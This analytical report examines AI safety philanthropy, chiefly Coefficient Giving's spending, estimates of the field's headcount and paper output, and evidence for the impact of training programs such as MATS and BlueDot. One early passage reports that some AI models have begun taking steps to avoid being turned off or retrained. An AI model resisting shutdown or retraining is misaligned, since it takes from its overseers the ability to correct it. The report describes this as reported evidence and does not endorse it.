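| People | MATS, a research training program, grew from 5 fellows to groups of about 100, and says over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in the field | Output and outcome |
| Organisations | Resolution, a new alignment organisation, received $160 million, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity | Input and output |
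| Research results | Governments and AI companies use some of the tests that grantees built, a trainee won a best-paper award, and researchers found early evidence for some predicted risks | Outcome |
| Policy effects | California's governor vetoed a safety bill, and US Senate forums led to no meaningful law in 2024 | Outcome |

Only the fifth row is about knowledge, and nearly all of it comes from the report on 2024. Coefficient Giving spent roughly $25 million that year on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Outsiders' use of these benchmarks is a good sign, because it means people other than the grantees found them useful. Berger also noted that new benchmarks regularly became obsolete soon after release.

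Of the progress that funders report, the evidence about risks is closest to a finding. Researchers had long predicted that advanced systems might act to preserve themselves, and some models had begun to take steps to avoid being turned off or retrained. Berger called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

The report also acknowledges failures. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and contributed to the political backlash, and thought Coefficient Giving had expanded its technical grants too slowly. One reason for the delay was "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending". Counts of fellows and workshops from those years would not have shown that disappointment. Berger didn't say which projects had disappointed, so other funders and researchers could learn little from the admission.

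A year later Berger was more optimistic, writing that better AI systems had made safety experiments easier, so the main bottlenecks were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful research paradigms. If that is right, money and headcount are reasonable guides to progress, because researchers already have productive methods and need more people to apply them. But a method can produce plenty of experiments without settling the field's disagreements. The letter doesn't list questions that the new work has answered, which would be the best evidence for Berger's claim.

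### What the totals include

Coefficient Giving has published three totals for 2024. Berger's report gives roughly $50 million for technical safety research, the 2026 letter gives $46 million for the technical team, and Oehlsen's post gives $168 million, which also covers security and field-building. The $1 billion expected in 2026 is about six times the $168 million, which is defined the same way. Comparing it with the $46 million would suggest a more than twentyfold rise, because that figure covers only the technical team.

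Much of the money goes to recruiting and training people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds this work, reports that the team gave over $150 million in 2025. The technical team gave $157 million. If the $351 million total includes both, Coefficient Giving spent about as much on recruiting and training people as on technical research.

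These figures are commitments, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Part of the 2026 total will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later. Large grants also make the totals vary sharply from year to year. The $160 million for Resolution equals almost half of the total committed in 2025.

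### Money as a stand-in

Oehlsen wrote that "our ultimate goal isn't to move money", and that Coefficient Giving puts impact ahead of spending when they conflict. She treats the dollar figures as a sign that staff are finding many opportunities they are excited about and approving them faster.

There is a good case for such stand-ins when results take years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. A funder that insisted on research results first would have turned it down. Money and people are easy to check, and a field can't do much research without them, so a sharp fall in either would be a warning.

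The case is weaker for old grants. Berger wrote in 2025 that some early grants were old enough to show "material signs of our impact in the world". Staff could now review the grants of 2015 to 2020 and publish what the field learned from each one.

Spending is also a good proxy only if a dollar represents roughly the same thing each year. In 2026, Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and encouraged its strongest grantees to plan larger budgets, including for computing and higher salaries. If a lab employs 20 researchers at $300,000 each and raises that to $450,000 to compete with AI companies, its budget grows from $6 million to $9 million, but it still has 20 researchers. The raise may be sensible if they would otherwise leave, but it doesn't mean that the funder has found more good ideas.

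Oehlsen doesn't suggest that standards have fallen, and expects to keep rejecting many good proposals. Coefficient Giving could make the proxy more convincing by publishing how many proposals it receives each year and what share it funds.

### Why the hurry?

Oehlsen gives two main reasons for speed. The first is that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, in which case research that starts too late may be useless. The second is that she expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready to spend the donors' money well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so she argues that money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

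In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because starting new organisations takes a lot of staff time for each dollar spent, but by September, Oehlsen expected it to nearly triple. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Faster approval is reasonable when staff time is scarcer than money, since a slow process can delay a good project as well as stop a bad one. But a funder that checks less before a grant needs to check more afterwards, and the September post describes only the reduction in checks beforehand.

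Coefficient Giving also announced Project Tailwind, a search for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. In a later update, it said the project's purpose was to find people to take on "critical, unsolved AI safety problems that no one owns". Progress on those problems is a better measure than the number of founders. Coefficient Giving could publish the list of problems now and report in three years which ones someone has solved, which remain open, and which turned out to be the wrong problems.

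### Asking people what influenced them

Coefficient Giving has also tried to learn whether its grants change people's careers. In late 2020 it surveyed 217 people who worked on, or were interested in, its priorities for the long-term future, including AI risk and biosecurity. It invited people whose careers its staff or advisers expected to be especially valuable, and about nine in ten replied.

Rose, who ran the survey, asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do, using both open questions and questions about 34 organisations, writers and groups. Among those 34, organisations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit, books and other content 20 to 30 percent, and local groups and discussion sites 10 to 20 percent. On a question that also let people credit individuals, conversations with specific people received about 30 percent. Rose had thought a few efforts might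 be over 100 times more influential than the rest, but the credit was spread much more evenly.

Advisers also gave each respondent a numerical weight, their best guess at the value of that person's career, and many of the results used these weights. The weighting makes sense for a funder that cares most about a few exceptional people. But those results partly measure influence on people the funder already rated highly, so they can't show whether those ratings were right.

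A second survey in 2023 asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Of 329 respondents, 60 percent named at least one program or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. The most common were university groups (25 percent), the career adviser 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and effective altruism conferences (12 percent). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Only six people named MATS, probably because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before the program had grown.

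The post on capacity-building lists several biases. The organisers found some respondents through the organisations they were trying to assess, and people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. Another important limitation, according to Rose, is that the 2020 survey mostly recorded success stories. Someone who joined a university group, disliked it and went into medicine would probably not have been invited.

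People can also truthfully list a program among their top four influences whether or not they needed it. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and a fellowship with an early boost but would probably have reached the field anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, believes Apollo Research, the testing organisation he founded, wouldn't exist without MATS.

The work a program adds depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose 100 people name a program as an influence, and each then works in the field for ten years. If none of them would otherwise have joined, the program added 1,000 years of work. If 20 joined only because of the program and the other 80 joined six months sooner because of it, it added 240 years.

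Other organisations repeat the finding without mentioning these limits. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites what appears to be the same survey to argue that AI safety wouldn't have grown nearly as much without field-building. 80,000 Hours is a Coefficient Giving grantee and was one of the influences that respondents named most often.

The capacity-building post also uses the surveys to support a "multiplier" argument for recruitment. A researcher who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field for life nearly doubles their combined contribution. This holds only if the work is worth doing, since two people on a useless project achieve no more than one. Counting recruits could not test the view of one commenter on the post, who thought that most current alignment work was useless, as in any field, and that most of AI safety's impact came from helping people understand the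 stakes.

### Forecasting what grants will do

Coefficient Giving's other careful method is forecasting. Staff who recommend a grant can attach predictions, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the results across all the funder's causes. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had scored 743 as true or false.

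Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70 percent prediction scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The staff scored 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answered 50 percent.

That modest result combines two different skills. Calibration means that events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time. Resolution means telling apart the events that will happen from those that won't. When half of all events happen, as was roughly true here, the formula is:

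Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + 0.25

The staff's resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which implies a miscalibration of only 0.004. They knew fairly well how uncertain to be, but weren't good at picking which outcomes would occur. Prieto suggests this is because they made most predictions in seconds or minutes. Events they considered at least 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, which suggests overconfidence, but there were only eight such predictions.

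Staff usually scored their own predictions, so they could be generous in unclear cases. The predictions they hadn't yet scored may also have turned out differently. Even so, few funders publish anything like this. GiveWell later gathered 660 forecasts about its own grants, of which 198 had results, and concluded that it still had a lot of work to do to make forecasting useful.

The choice of questions limits what these predictions can show about research. Prieto's examples include whether a grantee will hire staff, whether a trusted expert will think its work "very good", and whether the funder will want to renew the grant. The last is partly a prediction of the funder's own opinion. The funder's staff could also predict research results, for example by assigning a 40 percent chance that an outside team will reproduce a lab's main result on a different model by the end of 2028. Someone with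 no stake in the grant could then score the prediction.

### One main funder

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, relies on the judgement of a small group. Its capacity-building team had 11 staff in early 2026, about a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, which implies around 33 in total. Three of its longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy left in 2025, so it lost some of the people best placed to question its strategy while its spending was rising. Berger wrote that rebuilding an AI research team might be a priority for 2026.

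When a funder is this large, its internal problems can affect the whole field. Berger blamed the slow growth in technical grants partly on trouble hiring senior staff, including a failed search for someone to lead the work. If there had been five funders of similar size, researchers could have applied to the others while one was hiring.

Dependence on a funder also affects the evidence about the field. Coefficient Giving pays for training programs, career advice, research labs and the groups that track AI progress. It chose whom to survey about its programs, and its staff decide which experts to trust. These people may all be honest and still share a mistaken belief because the funder that selected them holds it. An outside review would help only if the reviewers' future income didn't depend on Coefficient Giving.

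Berger is aware of part of this danger. The 2026 letter warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees like subcontractors. Coefficient Giving has no single theory of change for AI and spreads its money across different approaches. It has also sought other donors. Across all its causes, they supplied about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024 and roughly a fifth in 2025. But many of those donors rely on its advice. Having several of them helps protect a lab if one runs out of money, but does little to protect it if the advice is wrong.

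### The new donors

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic, the AI company, went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Employees may also become large donors, though many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Berger has said he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

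None of this is yet money for AI safety. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The company also plans a charitable fund with 5 percent of its shares, but *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that much of Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company. The fund is meant for other giving, perhaps including help for workers affected by AI.

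The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave about $41 million in 2025 and held OpenAI shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It approved $1 billion in commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

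These totals cover all of the foundation's work, including medical research and community projects. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), one of its clearest public reports, announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., but those grants are for local services, arts and journalism. Its AI Resilience program supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September.

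New donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but they would bring a conflict of interest, because their wealth depends on companies whose products AI safety researchers are supposed to examine. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had a similar conflict as early investors in Anthropic, and moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. A researcher with critical findings about Anthropic would be safer with several funders, if at least one had no ties to the company.

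## How many people, organisations and papers does AI safety have?

Funders say AI safety needs more people. Recent estimates of how many it already has range from about 1,100 to "a few thousand", mostly because people disagree about who belongs to the field.

### Counting people, one organisation at a time

The most widely used figures come from Stephen McAleese, whose estimates 80,000 Hours relies on in its career advice. He counted the field in 2022 and again in 2025, in four steps:

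1. He listed the organisations that work on AI safety, separating technical research from other work such as policy and advocacy.
2. He estimated each organisation's full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each spend 20 hours a week on AI safety count as one FTE. He used staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and guessed where these ran out.
3. He added up the estimates and rounded the totals.
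4. He used each organisation's founding date to work out the size of the field in earlier years, and fitted a growth curve.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 277, rounded to 300 | About 600, at just under 70 active organisations |
| Other FTEs | 86, rounded to 100 | About 500, at 45 organisations |
| Total | About 400 | About 1,100 |

In 2022 McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total, calculated by adding up the lowest plausible figure for each organisation and then the highest. The total could reach either end only if all the guesses were wrong in the same direction, so the range overstates the uncertainty from errors in the guesses. But it doesn't allow for organisations missing from the list, which turned out to be a bigger problem.

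In the 2025 curves, the number of technical organisations has grown by 24 percent a year since 2010 and the number of technical FTEs by 21 percent. For policy and other work, the rate is about 30 percent. These rates depend on the assumption that each organisation has had its present staff since its first year. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a new start-up. McAleese accepts that this overstates the early figures and so understates growth. His 2022 model was instead based on each organisation growing steadily from zero. Its estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, compared with more than 100 in the new model.

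Estimates of the field's growth differ widely, so any single rate calls for caution. 80,000 Hours writes that the field grew by 3,000 percent between 2017 and 2025, or to 31 times its size. It compared McAleese's latest total with an early estimate of a few dozen people by Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours. McAleese's own curves imply that the field grew to about five to eight times its size over the same period.

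Most of the increase between his two lists looks real, and it came mainly from new organisations. The 21 technical groups he named in 2022 had about 200 FTEs between them. In 2025 the same groups had between about 200 and 240, depending on how one treats a duplicate entry, and three of them had closed. Groups founded in 2022 or later had about 285, including 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Roughly 95 more FTEs were at groups that existed before 2022 but had no entry of their own on the first list, so the rest of the increase partly reflects a better search.

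The policy figures are less reliable. Ten organisations on the 2025 list, with 107 of its 489 FTEs, date from before 2022 but don't appear on the earlier list. The fivefold rise from 100 to 500 therefore probably overstates the growth, though some of these organisations may have taken up AI safety only recently.

### What the lists miss

Readers quickly found gaps in the 2025 count. It lists 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there estimated the real number at 18. The researcher also pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the label.

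The list also has few Chinese groups. Its technical half includes one team at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, less than 2 percent of the total. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports Chinese authors on 12 percent of AI safety articles and 20 percent of the most cited ones. The data exclude articles with no English title or abstract, so the true shares could be higher.

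Some errors inflate the total. McAleese counted 25 full-time equivalents at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks McAleese had in mind.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all gone up. If each new search finds people who had already been working for years, the current estimate is probably too low as well. The reader suggested that the true technical total was 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the change in his model explained part of the increase.

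Safety staff at AI companies are particularly hard to count. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's lists have 105 FTEs at these companies. For OpenAI alone, Olson's figure is about 200 and McAleese's is 25. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in the six months between the two counts, so the counts probably cover different jobs. Mentat complains that it is unclear what Olson counted as safety work.

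### "A few thousand"

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* suggests that 1,100 might be an undercount, because the figure covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on AI systems that might seek power. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, says on its website that a few thousand people are "working to make AI go well", but doesn't explain how it got that number. Todd is confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue the wrong aims.

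The three statements are not independent measurements, since Todd helped to found 80,000 Hours and none of them includes a calculation. Todd says 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from an expert forecaster, but they remain unpublished.

Even so, the total is probably above 1,100. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 former BlueDot Impact students now have full-time AI safety roles. If all of those roles met McAleese's definition, a single course provider would have taught almost all 1,100 people. BlueDot Impact more likely counts jobs that McAleese leaves out, such as safety-related work at organisations missing from his lists.

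The table shows how much the answer can change with the definition. Its first two rows come from late 2022, when 80,000 Hours compared three ways of estimating the field's size and settled on a total of about 400.

| Choice | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Include the relevant share of academic research | One method that did so gave 580 technical FTEs, while the other two gave 196 and 267 |
| Include people in supporting roles | About 800 more people, on top of the 400 working directly on the problem |
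| Use Olson's figure for four AI companies | 373 people instead of McAleese's 105 |
| Count only the relevant part of the Leverhulme Centre | About 6 FTEs instead of 25 |

Counting academics and support staff could therefore raise the total from 1,100 to a few thousand without anyone new joining the field. Adding Olson's figure alone would raise it to only about 1,370.

Part-time work adds to the confusion. If 1,000 academics each spend a fifth of their time on safety, the field has 1,000 people but only 200 full-time equivalents. A funder planning a conference needs the first number, and one estimating how much research the field can do needs the second.

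Anyone counting also has to decide how much of AI ethics to include. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes two largely separate groups of researchers, one focused on existential risk and deceptive AI systems, and the other on present harms such as social bias. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk, but his 2025 list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which cover a much wider range of questions. Including all of AI ethics would make the count far larger.

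### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than people, because conferences publish lists of what they accept. In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot Impact classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The team used a language model to sort the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

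| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The total is 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 percent of everything the conferences accepted. Six subfields account for nearly nine in ten of them:

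- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 657 papers.
- Alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, has 457.
- Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail, has 298.
- Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has 286.
- Safeguards have 199.
- Scalable oversight has 164.

Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on scheming and deception, which barely existed in the early years, has 34 papers.

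ETO defines AI safety more widely, as any research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This would include many papers that the conference team filed under reliability. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data up to the end of 2023, also describes fast growth from a very small share of AI research. It dates the big jump to 2023, a year earlier than the conference data does. Because the two definitions are so different, their agreement on the direction is fairly good evidence that the growth is real.

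Safety papers are rare, so even a small error rate could greatly inflate their count. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 percent of the other 53,000 or so papers as safety research, it would add more than 500 false ones. For 2019, the error rate would be only 0.3 percent even if all nine papers it labelled as safety research were mistakes. But the classifier may make more mistakes on recent work, because far more papers now use words like "alignment" and "safety".

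The dataset also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of AI safety research. Counts of online work have gaps too. After Finke classified AI companies' publications in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a commenter pointed out that the count had probably missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place the company posts many of its safety results.

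### Who stands behind the papers

The team also searched the papers' full texts for safety organisations, training programs and funders. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 are about 5 percent of the safety papers, so even allowing for some missed credits, most of this research seems to depend on other money. Coefficient Giving therefore has much less influence over safety research at these conferences than over the organisations on McAleese's lists.

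The ranking of research organisations depends on how the team assigned credit. The training program MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. But the team credited a company only when its staff led the paper, while a training program could get credit just for being mentioned in the acknowledgements. Counting every paper with at least one author from the organisation puts Google DeepMind first with 107, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

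### Why did papers grow so much faster than people?

Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's count of technical FTEs doubled from about 300 to 600, while safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. That is 0.16 papers per FTE in 2022 and 1.24 in 2025. Something other than higher productivity almost certainly explains most of this roughly eightfold rise.

The conferences accepted about two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If AI safety's share had stayed at its 2022 level, it would have had about 118 papers in 2025. The other 626 are due to the increase in its share.

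Many of the new papers came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available texts did, or 16 percent. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point. The team also thinks it missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent.

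It is harder to know what these outsiders are doing. Some have probably taken up safety problems they used to ignore. Others may be doing much the same work as before under a new name, which Open Philanthropy's staff had worried about when they reviewed their early grants. This relabelling is most likely in alignment training. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, training on human feedback became an ordinary part of making a commercial chatbot. A paper that improves the method can count as alignment research even if its authors only wanted a more helpful chatbot. Safety's share of papers had its largest relative rise between 2023 and 2024, which fits this explanation.

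Dedicated safety researchers also seem to publish at conferences more often than they used to. Papers with a link to the listed organisations or funders rose from 5 to 150 in seven years, while McAleese's curve implies that technical headcount rose less than fourfold. If people who used to post their results on a forum now submit them to NeurIPS, the count rises even if they do no more research. Such a shift may still be an improvement, because conference reviewers from outside the field can find mistakes.

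Researchers could test these explanations with data the team has already published. They could pick 200 safety papers from 2025 and read what the people who wrote them published in 2021. If most had been working on similar methods without mentioning safety, relabelling would explain much of the rise. Researchers could also remove words such as "safe" and "aligned" from the abstracts and see how many papers the classifier still picked out.

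The two kinds of count give different impressions of whether safety is catching up with the rest of AI. 80,000 Hours reports that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both staff and funding, but safety's share of papers at the conferences has risen 25-fold. Both can be true, because companies employ many people who never publish at conferences.

### Using the counts

Headcounts and paper counts are most useful together, because each covers work the other misses. The table compares the number of papers in four subfields with the number of FTEs at active groups that McAleese lists under the same or a similar heading.

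| Subfield | Papers, 2019–2026 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | About 120 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 100 |
| Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents | 27 | 8 |
| Control, or preventing harm from AI systems that may be misaligned | 9 | 11 |

Testing models for dangerous capabilities produces few papers but employs 100 people, half of them in a British government institute. Much of their work probably ends up in reports instead. Control and agent foundations have few papers and few people, so they are more likely to be neglected. But the FTE figures leave out researchers at larger organisations such as Google DeepMind, so a funder should ask people who work on these subjects before deciding that either needs more money. A subject can also have few researchers because others have tried it and found it unproductive.

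The counts can also help with hiring plans. According to 80,000 Hours, the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that the field will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, but only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. At 21 percent annual growth, a technical field of 600 FTEs adds about 125 positions a year, and even a field of 3,000 would add only about 630. Some fellows will take more than one program or go to work elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving's larger budget may speed up hiring. But most research fellows won't find a research job in the field unless the number of jobs grows much faster than before.

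Other roles go unfilled. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of a fellowship, but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run it. 80,000 Hours concludes that more people should go into field-building. It is a field-building organisation itself, but the numbers at least support the view that a funder with money for another training program should consider training managers and organisers before adding more research places.

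## Do training programs show that they add researchers?

A funder deciding whether to pay for more training places needs to know how many people the training adds to AI safety. Programs mostly publish the share of their former fellows who now work in the field, which includes those who would have entered it anyway.

### What MATS claims

MATS pairs fellows with established researchers for 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and most fellows then stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. When it invited applications for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows, who had helped write more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. By the autumn round, it had trained more than 500 researchers and counted over 200 papers and 12,300 citations.

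In both announcements, MATS reports that about 80 percent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. The autumn announcement, like an earlier call, limits this figure to people who finished before 2025, while the MATS home page gives it for alumni in general. The limit matters because recent fellows have had less time to find a job or to leave the field. The summer call doesn't explain how MATS arrived at the figure.

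MATS has published more detail about its surveys. In 2024 it reported that 72 alumni of its first four programs had replied, a response rate of 46 percent. Of these, 56 (78 percent) said they were working on alignment, 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent independently. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so about 85 didn't reply. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those 85 were, to 90 percent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

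In the same survey, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. This result is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and answering "possibly" rules out very little. Thirty percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to do this work. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer, 24 percent mentioned alignment research without a mentor, 13 percent alignment research with one, and 21 percent a job at a technology company outside alignment.

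A later survey in 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills let a person do research they couldn't have done before, while a stronger résumé may only help them beat another applicant to the same job.

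### BlueDot's 105 and 20

BlueDot Impact's staff tried more directly to separate the people they had added to the field from those they had only taught. They studied a 2022 alignment course that had received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of £440 each. They estimated from the application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. Two years later, they searched for the alumni online, surveyed them, and found 123 working on it roughly full-time.

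That is an increase of 105 people, but 85 of them had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and had at least tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had planned a different career or made no plans. BlueDot concluded that these 20 wouldn't be in the field without the course, although elsewhere in the same analysis it claimed this only for "most" of them.

| Whom to count | People | Share of the 342 | Course cost per person |
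|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone now working in AI safety | 123 | 36% | £1,220 |
| Those who started after the course began | 105 | 31% | £1,430 |
| Those BlueDot thinks it added | 20 | 6% | £7,520 |

Even at £7,520, the course looks cheap if the 20 are real additions. The count of 20 could be too high, because ChatGPT came out later in 2022 and drew many people's attention to AI, perhaps including some of the 20. It could also be too low, because people often drop tentative plans, and the course may have kept some of the 85 from dropping theirs. BlueDot believes it helped the 85 find good roles sooner, but didn't estimate how much sooner.

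BlueDot also knew little in 2022 about who attended the sessions, so some of the 123 may have learned little from the course. The best evidence may have been among the 108 applicants who didn't get a place. If a quarter of them now worked in AI safety too, most of the increase would probably have happened without the course.

### An outside look at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks or months, mostly online and part-time. Its organisers commissioned an outside evaluation, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which appeared in January 2024.

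Arb's researchers looked up 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting their camp project and work that followed from it. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left 8 who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

The researchers also surveyed participants from every camp, but only 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four of them said the camp was pivotal to their move into alignment research. That is 17 percent of those who replied, but only 1.6 percent of all participants if it was pivotal for nobody else. Arb Research estimated the true share at 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. At 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, each added researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

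Looking people up gave a much better sample than the survey because it didn't depend on who chose to reply. But many participants were young, and young people often publish for the first time in any two- or three-year period. Arb had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't attended, and acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested. Arb also didn't try to judge the quality of the participants' research.

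Arb was also not fully independent of the camp. Both of its directors had attended the camp, and the assessment presents one of them, Gavin Leech, as typical of the researchers the camp produces. But Sam Holton, who wrote the assessment, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed and was surprised to find several clear cases.

### Several programs, one researcher

Adding up the programs' own figures would count some people more than once. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. Of these, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, 80 beforehand and 72 afterwards, with some in both groups. The nine programs' totals add up to 665, apparently because some people belong to two of them. If a fellow goes from AI Safety Camp to MATS and then to a job at a lab, both programs can list the job among their results.

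Clay also found that around 80 percent of the alumni still worked in AI safety. This matches MATS's figure but only weakly supports it. Clay judged who counted quickly and without a formal definition, and included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which people who left the field may not do. The data also don't show what share would have entered the field without a fellowship, which Clay calls the "Golden Egg".

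### The audit of 17 programs

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety checked what 17 talent programs had published about their own results. The programs included MATS, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, Anthropic's fellowship and the Horizon Fellowship, which trains people for policy work. The specialist used AI to find the claims, then compared every figure with the program's live web page.

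| What the auditor looked for | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a group of fellows started | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

Programs often made their strongest claims where readers could not easily check them. LASR Labs, a research program, reported only in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety. The Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70 percent (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot stated that 25 percent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but did not define an impactful role or explain how it counted them. Programs that published full reports, including MATS, tended to give lower figures and admit more limitations.

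AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest programs, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS said this was because the camp had struggled to raise money and needed the evidence, while better-funded programs had less reason to ask for it. He added that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them.

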